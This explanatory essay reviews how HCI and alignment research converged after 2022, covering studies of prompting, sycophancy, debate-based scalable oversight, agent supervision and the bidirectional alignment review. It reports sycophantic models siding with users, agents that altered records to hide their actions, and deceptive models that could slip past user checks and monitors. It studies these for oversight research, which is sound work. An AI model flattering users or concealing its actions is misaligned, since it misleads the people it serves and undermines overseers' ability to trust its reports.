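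The lack of suitable systems was at most part of the explanation, since recommender systems were widespread by 2017 and most researchers in both communities still didn't study them. But it mattered for scalable oversight. HCI researchers usually study tools that people can try, and in 2019 Irving and Askell had to ask people to pretend to be the AI. By 2023, anyone with a web browser could argue with an actual AI system.

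## How did language models bring HCI and alignment research together after 2022?

In early 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Alignment researchers had developed RLHF partly as a step toward supervising advanced AI, but it also improved OpenAI's product. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a similarly trained model with a chat interface. It had a million users within five days, as Lee, Srivastava and colleagues note in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022).

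Chat models gave HCI and alignment researchers the same object to study. Because training depends on people's judgments of answers, alignment researchers needed to know when those judgments go wrong. HCI researchers wanted to know how people steer a model by writing to it, and whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. These interests overlap because contractors who rank answers for training and users who decide whether to believe an answer have a similar task, judging whether an answer is good.

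### Early studies of people using language models

Developers usually compare models by their scores on fixed sets of test questions. Lee and colleagues at Stanford tested whether the model with the best score also helps people most. They recorded 1,015 sessions in which people used one of four models to hold a conversation, take a quiz, solve a crossword, summarize a text or write a metaphor. They looked at how people worked as well as the result, and asked the users for their opinions.

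In the quiz, 342 online workers answered half the questions with a model's help. Those who had TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, got 69% of these questions right, compared with 48% to 54% for those who had one of the other three models. But on nutrition, people did best with a much smaller model that scored worst when it answered alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that better scores do "not always" mean better interaction. Such reversals were a minority, and each topic had only six questions, so one odd question could have caused a reversal.

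The crossword results are a stronger reason to study users. People found TextDavinci the most helpful model, but it clearly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles. On another puzzle, they did worse with either of the two tuned models than with the untuned ones. The researchers suspect that people mistook fluent misinformation for help.

Tuning also made conversation duller. When a user mentioned having a cat, TextDavinci produced five possible replies, all of them questions about the cat's name. An untuned model's replies were more varied, but one of them, "This sentence is false," had nothing to do with the cat. People were about equally willing to keep talking to either model.

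To change a model's behavior, people had to write a prompt, a set of written instructions for the model. In *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people without AI expertise to improve a chatbot that talks someone through a recipe, using only prompts. Most worked by trial and error, and tended to take one good reply as proof that they had fixed a problem. They also instructed the model as they would a person, which led them to avoid some effective techniques, such as giving it sample dialogues.

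The study had only ten participants, so it can show that people make such mistakes but not how common they are, and newer models follow plain instructions better. Still, it gave alignment researchers a small, concrete example of how people struggle to specify what they want, a familiar problem in their field. It also suggested a remedy from HCI, a tool that tests each new prompt on many conversations.

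### Three ways to align on one request

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, combined ideas from both fields. One of them was Martin Wattenberg, who had co-founded Google's PAIR group. They start from the HCI idea that users must cross two "gulfs," first to tell a system what they want and then to understand what it did. With AI, users often describe only the result and leave the method to the machine, so Terry and colleagues add a third gulf for the process. They illustrate all three with the request "Write a TODO app":

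| Part | What the user and the AI have to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What to make | The assistant proposes a web app in which people can add and delete tasks |
| Process | How to make it | It names the software libraries and coding style it will use, and the user may decide to write part of the code to learn how |
| Evaluation | Whether the result is right | The user runs the app in an isolated environment and reads comments that explain the code |

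The scheme makes it easier to say what is wrong with a system. For example, an assistant that writes a perfect app in a language the user cannot maintain has failed at specification. The 2026 paper *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* extends the point to testing. On its reading, a model fails at evaluation if users cannot verify its answers, even when those answers are correct.

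Terry and colleagues recognize that evaluation is sometimes infeasible. Twelve referees spent four years on a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem about packing spheres, and could not certify it. But Terry and colleagues focus on someone using an AI for a particular task, so they deliberately say little about AI safety or deceptive AI. A deceptive assistant could agree to a sensible specification, describe a plausible process and pass the tests its user thought of.

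### Principles written by people outside the lab

In late 2022 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers concerned about AI risk, published a method called Constitutional AI. A model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and Anthropic trains it on the results. People can read and argue about the list, which they cannot do with thousands of raters' choices. The method also raises the question of who should write the list.

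ConstitutionMaker, a tool from Google, helps designers write the principles a chatbot should follow (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023). The chatbot offers three possible replies at each turn, and the designer can praise one, criticize it or rewrite it. The tool suggests reasons for the praise or criticism and turns the feedback into a rule. For instance, a designer who dislikes a long reply might get a rule to answer in two sentences. The tool adds the rule to the chatbot's prompt without retraining the model, so the rule affects only that chatbot.

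In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers used the votes to select rules, then grouped and rewrote them by hand before training a model on them. One of the researchers, Esin Durmus, had also worked on Stanford's study of interaction.

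According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the publicly guided model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The same paper warns that choosing principles this way is a kind of majority rule, which gives little protection to a minority that a popular principle would hurt. The researchers also kept some influence through their rewording. *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows each principle, so a principle could win the vote without changing the chatbot's behavior.

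### When people prefer the answer that harms them

User research and RLHF both often treat people's approval as a sign of success, but sycophancy shows how approval can mislead. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

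Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half had a sycophantic chatbot, and the others had one designed not to flatter them. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

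In another of the experiments, researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The label made no significant difference to the effect, so designers may not be able to protect users through disclosure. Cheng and colleagues suggest in their 2025 preprint that the effect may occur because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

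The 800 participants reported their intentions just after the chat, and some may have been right about their conflicts. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gathered evidence over a longer period in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In the main study, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

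By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to keep using the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. Letting users choose a chatbot's style would therefore not remove the problem.

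### Dependence and loss of autonomy

Evidence on dependence is less clear. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot for four weeks. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the version they used made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more.

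Researchers also disagree with users about what dependence is. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing measures of AI dependence did not match participants' own reports. How often people turned to a chatbot seemed a better indicator than how long they stayed. People who used chatbots to improve their abilities, which is close to what Engelbart wanted from computers, were also more likely to feel dependent. This feeling could be a warning sign or just a normal part of relying on a useful tool.

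In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) look for something more specific, disempowerment. They consider a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no more disempowered than before. The physicians who feared deskilling would probably still worry about such a loss, because the tool that replaces the skill can fail.

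The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used an automated system to rate 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, without reading them. In some, users had the AI write dozens of romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me." The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, which could still mean up to 1,500 in this sample alone.

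The researchers rated what a conversation could lead to, because they seldom knew what users did afterwards. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who gave feedback may also have changed.

Users gave these moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of model that scores replies in RLHF. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. A company that trained on either signal could make the problem worse while its satisfaction figures improved. Fixing this problem takes both HCI researchers, who know how to find out what users think of a conversation weeks later, and alignment researchers, who know how a training signal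 changes a model.

### Testing oversight on people

Irving and Askell had asked in 2019 for experiments on human judges, and by 2025 researchers could run them with real AI systems. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that HCI researchers had studied people's tendency to trust machines and to favor what they already believe, but scalable oversight researchers rarely had.

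In their first experiment, 192 people answered four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question an older GPT model that they knew was right most of the time. The model alone would have scored 75%, and people who consulted it scored 71%. Reading arguments for both answers first did not improve accuracy overall, though it helped when the model was wrong.

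The second experiment gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check the model's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half also received a model-written list of things to look up. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

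An earlier experiment had been more encouraging, with people and a model together outscoring either alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data, they found signs of a simple strategy on factual questions: people answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest. If a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of any group of questions, then:

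accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

With invented values of k = 30% and m = 75%, the pair scores 82.5%, 7.5 points more than the model alone. Nobody has to assess the model's reasoning to get this result. If the model improves to 95%, the person adds only 1.5 points. The strategy works well today but helps least with the very capable models that scalable oversight is meant for.

Debate looks better in some experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they followed a debate between AIs, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared five arrangements, including one in which a person deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite answers. The researchers limited replies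 to 50 words so that people would keep reading, a kind of detail that HCI experiments often depend on.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by contrast, raters checking facts did no better with a debate than without help. They also did no worse when the AI was wrong, so they may have ignored the debate. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its evidence or its confidence.

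The choice of comparison probably explains part of the disagreement. In several debate experiments, the single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it is a poor strategy and debate easily looks better. In ordinary use, the adviser is usually right, and people have to do better than they would by simply believing it, which Recchia and colleagues' participants could not do.

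### Supervising agents

Agents make checking harder because they take many steps while the user does something else. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that can use a web browser, lets people edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that cannot be undone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could find Magentic-UI's errors. The researchers included Saleema Amershi, who led the work on Microsoft's 2019 guidelines.

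In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent everyday tasks, such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together reached a wrong result in 16 of the 31 completed attempts at the set tasks. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and she believed it, although the browser showed only two.

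The researchers then tried other ways to present the agent's work. A flowchart of its steps did worst, because people who saw a reasonable process tended to accept a wrong answer. A summary of the task's requirements did best. In the third study, also with 12 people, a new design based on these results helped them find errors faster (Hedges' g = −0.65). Accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18), though 12 people are too few to rule out a real gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). A design that saves time but adds false confidence would look successful if it were judged only by user satisfaction.

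Professional programmers have had more practice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. Besides reviewing finished work, the developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it as it ran. Setting limits is promising because it doesn't require anyone to notice an error later, but interviews cannot show how many errors it prevents.

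For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers interviewed 12 people about their everyday use of AI and found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. They then tracked the eye movements and bodily responses of 36 people as they programmed with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no outward sign. Such tracking can catch lapses that people don't notice and so would never report in an interview.

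### Everyday tuning or AI risk?

Much of this work brought HCI closer to the everyday tuning of models. Researchers can study bad prompts or flattering chatbots without believing that AI will ever escape human control. *SPEAR* (2026), which extends Terry and colleagues' scheme to agents, defines alignment as a process through which people and AI "develop, maintain, and repair shared understanding." This describes a cooperative agent that sometimes makes mistakes, while AI risk researchers also have to plan for an agent that fully understands its user and works against her.

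The experiments on scalable oversight are closer to AI risk research because their question came from it. But the models they tested were mostly wrong by accident or because researchers had told them to argue for a wrong answer. Successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' study often caught the model contradicting itself, but the researchers warn that this would probably fail against a model that was good at deception. The studies of agents have a similar limit. The pizza log was inaccurate by mistake, whereas some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered records to hide what they had done.

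Sharma and colleagues make the most direct connection. They link their findings to "gradual disempowerment," the idea that people could lose control of the economy and culture without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in one role after another. They suggest that teams of people and AI may first outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams have mostly stopped making their own judgments, important work could drift away from human values even though a person still formally approves it. Risk researchers study this kind of scenario, and it depends on the kind of behavior HCI researchers observe. However, the data covers only the behavior. A man who lets a chatbot write his love letters has given up some autonomy, but this is weak evidence about who will run the economy.

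HCI and alignment researchers could combine their work more fully in an experiment like the one in *Looks Fine to Me*. They could have an agent hide a flaw where it expects programmers not to look, instead of giving the programmers work with an accidental flaw.

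## Did the bidirectional alignment reviews and workshops join the two fields?

Hua Shen, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, led the most organized attempt to connect HCI and alignment research. In June 2024 she and 23 colleagues posted a review of both fields under the name "bidirectional human-AI alignment," which covers fitting AI to people and helping people understand, question and adapt to AI. A workshop, a discussion session and a tutorial followed in 2025. These efforts brought HCI researchers together with people who tune language models, but AI risk researchers took only a small part.

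### How the team chose 411 papers

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews 411 papers, selected from an initial 34,213. Most of the initial papers were published between January 2019 and January 2024, and nearly all came from leading conferences on HCI (CHI, CSCW, UIST and IUI), language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and machine learning (NeurIPS and ICLR). The team narrowed them to 2,136 with a keyword search of titles and abstracts, then kept 411 that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how developers had built human values into AI.

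The team reports that a paper passed the keyword search if it contained at least one keyword. Only 6% of papers on AI and HCI passed, which seems too few given that the keywords include "model," "user" and "evaluation." The researchers probably required some combination of terms. If so, another team could not repeat the search exactly from their description.

Thirteen researchers labeled the papers by the topics they covered. Shen read all 411 in the first round, and the other 12 divided the papers between an HCI team and a team for language processing and machine learning. After settling on a framework, two people labeled every paper again and agreed 78% of the time.

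That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because coders also agree by chance. Suppose a topic appears in 20% of papers and two coders each pick 20% at random. Then:

agreement by chance = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%

agreement beyond chance = (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.31

Perfect agreement would score 1 on the second measure. The true level of chance agreement depends on how common each topic was. The review is therefore a better guide to which topics are common or rare than to exact numbers.

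### Two directions and four questions

Shen and colleagues took their definition of alignment from Terry and colleagues, the group that had divided the subject into specification, process and evaluation. They then sorted the 411 papers into two directions with two questions each:

| Direction | Question | Example for AI-drafted discharge letters |
|---|---|---|
| AI to humans | What do people value, and how can they specify it? | Physicians write a rule that every letter must list changes in medication |
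| AI to humans | How can developers build those values into AI? | The vendor trains the model on letters that physicians have corrected |
| Humans to AI | How do people learn to understand and question AI? | A course teaches physicians which omissions are common |
| Humans to AI | How do people and society change in response to AI? | A hospital studies whether junior doctors still learn to write letters themselves |

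Research on the first two questions comes mostly from machine learning and includes RLHF. The last two belong more to HCI. In a 2020 experiment, for instance, Shen and Ting-Hao Huang found that explanations AI researchers considered effective did not help people work out where an AI had gone wrong. In a 2024 study, Zhuoyan Li and colleagues found that AI assistance changed how people wrote and how they saw their own writing. Shen and colleagues argue that such changes place new demands on the next version of the AI, so the two directions form a loop.

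The team also had to decide what AI should be aligned with. Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, they considered instructions, intentions, preferences, desires, interests and values. These can conflict. For example, a physician might instruct an assistant to keep every letter to one page. She intends each letter to contain everything the next doctor needs, but her habit of signing quickly suggests that she prefers short letters. If the assistant left out an allergy to keep a letter short, it would satisfy her instruction and her apparent preference but not her intention.

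Shen and colleagues chose values as the goal of alignment, and define them as what people "morally ought to do, as defined by individuals or society." As in value sensitive design, they want AI to respect the differing values of everyone it affects, including people who never use it. This goal is more demanding than obedience to the user, but developers must still decide what to do when, for example, a patient's values conflict with a hospital's.

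### Sixty-nine values

Shen and colleagues organized the values using a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that is meant to apply across cultures. It has four broad groups: openness to change, self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature). The team added a fifth group for what people want from AI tools, divided into usability and human-likeness. The full list has 69 example values. For more than a third of them, including loyalty, family security and protecting the environment, the team found no papers.

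Schwartz's theory also treats a person's values as ranked by importance. Two physicians may both value honesty and kindness but rank them differently, and so disagree about how bluntly a letter should describe a patient's drinking. A model trained on the pooled choices of many raters learns one ranking, probably the majority's. Shen and colleagues warn that this can neglect marginalized groups.

The theory is less useful for deciding what research is missing. It lists what people want from life, including "an exciting life," and an AI that drafts letters doesn't need a view on that. It also fits AI risk research poorly, because it includes power as something people value, whereas risk researchers worry about a machine that acquires it. Shen and colleagues recognize the problem and give power-seeking as an example of a value that may be undesirable in an AI.

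The term "human-likeness" would bother Ben Shneiderman, who spent years arguing that designers should build tools instead of imitation people. But the team used the term broadly, to cover transparency, which he wants, as well as autonomy, which he mostly doesn't want.

### What the papers had in common

The fields differed most clearly in how people tell an AI what they want. Machine-learning and language researchers mostly use numbers and text, especially ratings and rankings of a model's answers. HCI researchers also use sketches, gestures and the user's location. In TaleBrush, an HCI project from 2022, a writer draws a line showing the rise and fall of a character's fortunes, and a language model writes a story to match.

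The fields also use people's responses differently. Machine-learning researchers turn them into training data, while HCI researchers usually collect them from people using a finished system and analyze them to learn about those people. As a result, developers seldom train on the richer signals, and HCI researchers seldom study the ratings and rankings on which training depends. The second gap may be easier to close, since studying how tired raters compare two letters, for example, requires no new algorithm.

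Richer signals would not always give a better model, because they are as ambiguous as other behavior. A physician may reread a sentence because it is wrong, because it is badly written, or because a nurse interrupted her.

Shen and colleagues found several other gaps. Researchers test AI with automated methods much more often than with people. They explain an AI's individual decisions more often than they teach the general skills people need to use and question AI. They have also done little research on how AI changes relationships and society.

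The most important finding about the distance from AI risk research is that most studies of people working with AI treat the AI as a less capable assistant. Scalable oversight assumes that the AI is more capable than the people overseeing it. Shen and colleagues expect the situation to change and call for research on how people can check and learn from AI that is better than they are at a task.

They cite one encouraging example, a 2023 study in which Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported that superhuman programs for the board game Go had improved human players' decisions by leading them to try more novel moves. But Go players can eventually tell whether a strange move was good because the game ends with a winner, while a physician who receives a strange diagnosis from an AI may never learn whether it was correct.

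### From a review to a series of meetings

The first two meetings took place in the same week of April 2025. The machine-learning conference ICLR held a workshop in Singapore, and CHI held a discussion session in Yokohama. ICLR's *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2025) lists 15 organizers and emphasizes training techniques, such as reinforcement learning that lets an AI keep adapting after its release. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) presented the CHI session in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Ten of that session's 11 organizers also organized the Singapore workshop, so largely the same group was recruiting in both fields.

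The organizers' figures suggest high interest in the workshops. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, their proposal for a further workshop, reports more than 100 submissions to the ICLR workshop, more than 100 participants in a full room at CHI, and over 250 members in an online discussion channel. The organizers had reason to emphasize these numbers because they were proposing another event, but a full room at CHI is still good evidence that HCI researchers wanted to discuss alignment.

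In 2025 NeurIPS accepted a revised version of the review, *Position*, for its track of position papers. *Position* urges researchers to state what they mean by "alignment" and to treat it as a changing relationship between people and AI. Shen also started a tutorial on human-AI alignment at that year's conference. HCI researchers had long complained that machine-learning researchers ignored them, so getting their agenda into a leading machine-learning conference was an achievement.

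For CHI 2026 in Barcelona, the organizers planned a three-hour workshop with short talks, posters and two group exercises. Participants would first map problems and possible solutions, then outline short papers together. The organizers hoped some of these outlines would lead to lasting collaborations. Such collaborations would be a better sign than attendance that the fields had joined, because people can attend a workshop without changing what they study.

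### How much AI risk research did they include?

Shen and colleagues' selection of papers favored everyday tuning. They left out conference workshops, although alignment researchers used these to present work that mainstream conferences might not take. They also excluded research on attacks and defenses, and on games, robots and AI agents that train against each other. They considered only a neural network's outputs, not what happens inside it. These rules kept the project manageable but excluded much of the work on interpretability, assistance games and models that resist their overseers.

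The rules may also have affected the finding about less capable AI. Researchers had run experiments on debate in which the judge knew less than the debaters, but many of these first appeared as preprints or at workshops, which the main search did not cover. The finding is probably right about HCI, but it is weaker evidence about research on human oversight as a whole.

The review has one short paragraph on existential risk, near the start. Shen and colleagues report that some researchers expect advanced AI to seek power after its release, and that some language models have sought money and influence in text-based games. Another short paragraph defines scalable oversight as reducing the time and effort of supervision and helping the supervisors. Shen and colleagues acknowledge there that people may become unable to check complex work at all, but do not discuss debate or other proposed oversight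 methods. Neither subject has its own category in the framework.

Shen and colleagues return to both subjects at the end, as part of a long-term challenge they call "safeguarding co-adaptation." They want systems that operators can halt or redirect, and training exercises and dashboards for the people who supervise them. Because people cannot watch every AI, automatic monitors would learn what normal behavior looks like and report departures from it. They also propose comparing what an AI says with activity inside its network, much as a polygraph compares a person's answers with her pulse, though psychologists widely doubt that polygraphs can detect lies.

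These proposals are sensible, and some combine the two fields well. Designing a dashboard is an HCI problem, and deciding what it should measure is partly an alignment problem. But they come from the section on future research, so they aren't based on the 411 papers. They also assume that the monitors can rely on an AI's records, but some of the Hugging Face agents had altered such records.

The reference list has 243 entries, fewer than the number of papers in the review, so it only partly shows what the team read. It includes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," papers Stuart Russell wrote or co-wrote, and a 2024 warning by Yoshua Bengio and others about extreme risks. It leaves out Nick Bostrom, the original paper on assistance games, and Irving and Askell's invitation to social scientists, an earlier call for the kind of collaboration Shen wanted. But Shneiderman and Eric Horvitz are missing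 too, so the team did not simply favor older HCI work over work on AI risk.

Shen and colleagues say that alignment research in machine learning and philosophy often treats the problem as static and one-way. They first cite a surprisingly weak source for this, Wikipedia's article on AI alignment, and later say that their own review confirmed it. The description fits a model that a company trains once on raters' choices, but not the assistance games of 2016, in which the person and the robot adjust to each other.

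The people involved came mostly from HCI, language processing and machine learning. The 24 researchers worked at universities, Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and none listed an affiliation with an AI risk organization. The National Science Foundation funded part of the work. Keynote speakers at the ICLR workshop included Been Kim (2025) and Dan Bohus (2025). Kim is known for research on interpretability, which AI risk researchers also study, and Bohus for systems that talk with people in physical spaces.

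Some people linked the two fields more closely. Dawn Song, an organizer of the ICLR workshop, had helped write the 2024 warning with Bengio. Diyi Yang, who spoke at Stanford's discussion of the Hugging Face attack, had helped write the review and organize both 2025 meetings. The 2026 workshop's organizers invited Lama Ahmad of OpenAI's Safety Systems team to give a keynote. But a few such people had also attended the earlier meetings, and no shared agenda had followed.

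The framework could hold much more AI risk research than the review included. The experiments in which people judge debates between AIs, for example, belong under the third question, about how people learn to question AI. To include them, a later review would have to search preprints, workshops and the alignment community's forums.

### Should people be aligned to AI?

"Aligning humans to AI" sounds like a demand that people accommodate machines. Companies already benefit when customers get used to a product's faults, and the phrase could make getting them used to those faults seem like a research goal. It could also shift responsibility from a product's maker to its users. If an assistant leaves out diagnoses, its maker should fix it before hospitals train physicians to look for omissions.

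Shen and colleagues answer this in their definition, under which the second direction should support people in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to AI advancements." That covers learning when to distrust a system, auditing it and deciding not to use it. They include a study by Dasha Pruss on judges who resisted a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. On this reading, a physician who learns how unreliable an AI is aligns herself to it.

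This answer works well for the first two verbs but less well for "adapting." The same part of the review covers efforts to "re-calibrate societal acceptance, and manage potential backlash," as if backlash were a problem to contain. It discusses the resisting judges under "Shifts in AI Acceptance." But the judges may have been right about the program, in which case the program should change. Critics of human-centered AI had objected to promises of "empowerment" on similar grounds.

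The NeurIPS version softens the phrase to "aligning humans *with* AI," but *Position* still describes this as adaptation to "rapidly advancing AI technologies." That wording treats the speed of AI progress as a given that people must respond to. People can also respond by asking companies to slow down, an option many AI risk researchers would want included.

A deeper difficulty is that the two directions need different standards of success. Suppose researchers measure misalignment as the gap between the share of letters a physician wants to check line by line and the share the assistant leaves her time to check:

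gap = |share she wants to check − share she has time to check|

If a physician wants to check 90% of the AI's output but has time for only 30%, the gap is 60 points. A faster way to check would close it, but so would six months of habit if she came to feel that checking 30% was enough. Both outcomes get a perfect score on this measure, though patients are no safer in the second. Researchers therefore also need a standard that doesn't depend on the match between person and machine, such as how many errors reach patients or whether the physician would have approved beforehand of the change in how much checking she considers enough.

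Shen and colleagues see part of this danger. They want researchers to keep examining how AI changes people's values, abilities and relationships, and list the loss of jobs and purpose among the harms to avoid. They do not say how to tell which changes people should welcome and which they should resist.

### Other work on mutual adaptation

Other researchers pursued similar ideas at the first Workshop on Human-AI Coevolution, which ICLR (2025) also hosted, the day before Shen's workshop. It covered feedback loops in which people and AI keep changing each other, both in individual work and in institutions such as hospitals and courts. "Coevolution" describes a process rather than a goal, so it doesn't imply that people ought to fit the machine, but it also gives designers less guidance than "alignment" about what to aim for.

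*Co-Alignment* (2025) treats mutual adaptation as a technical method. In its experiments, two partners, one of them a computer program standing in for a person, adapted to each other as they worked. The ways of communicating that they developed outperformed hand-designed ones by 84%, and their joint performance held up 23% better in unfamiliar conditions. The paper acknowledges that researchers still have to test the method on people, so its claim that two-way adaptation improves safety is still a hypothesis when the partner is a person.

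The method limits adaptation with a budget based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

KL = Σ p(new) × ln(p(new) / p(old))

Suppose a physician used to approve 60% of drafts as written. If she now approves 80%, the divergence is about 0.09. If she approves only 40%, it is about 0.08. A budget of 0.1 would allow both changes, although the first may mean she has become careless and the second that she has learned to spot omissions. The budget limits the size of a change regardless of whether it is good. *Co-Alignment* concedes that technical bounds can't settle how much influence an AI should have over people's thinking.

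Alignment researchers had already worked on that question. Shen and colleagues cite "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" (2024), in which Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, study what an AI should pursue when its actions can change what a person wants. The AI could serve the preferences the person has now, those she will have later, or those she would have had without the AI. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such definitions of alignment and find a problem with each. Some give the AI a reason to change people in ways they would not want, and the others make it so cautious that it may do little to help.
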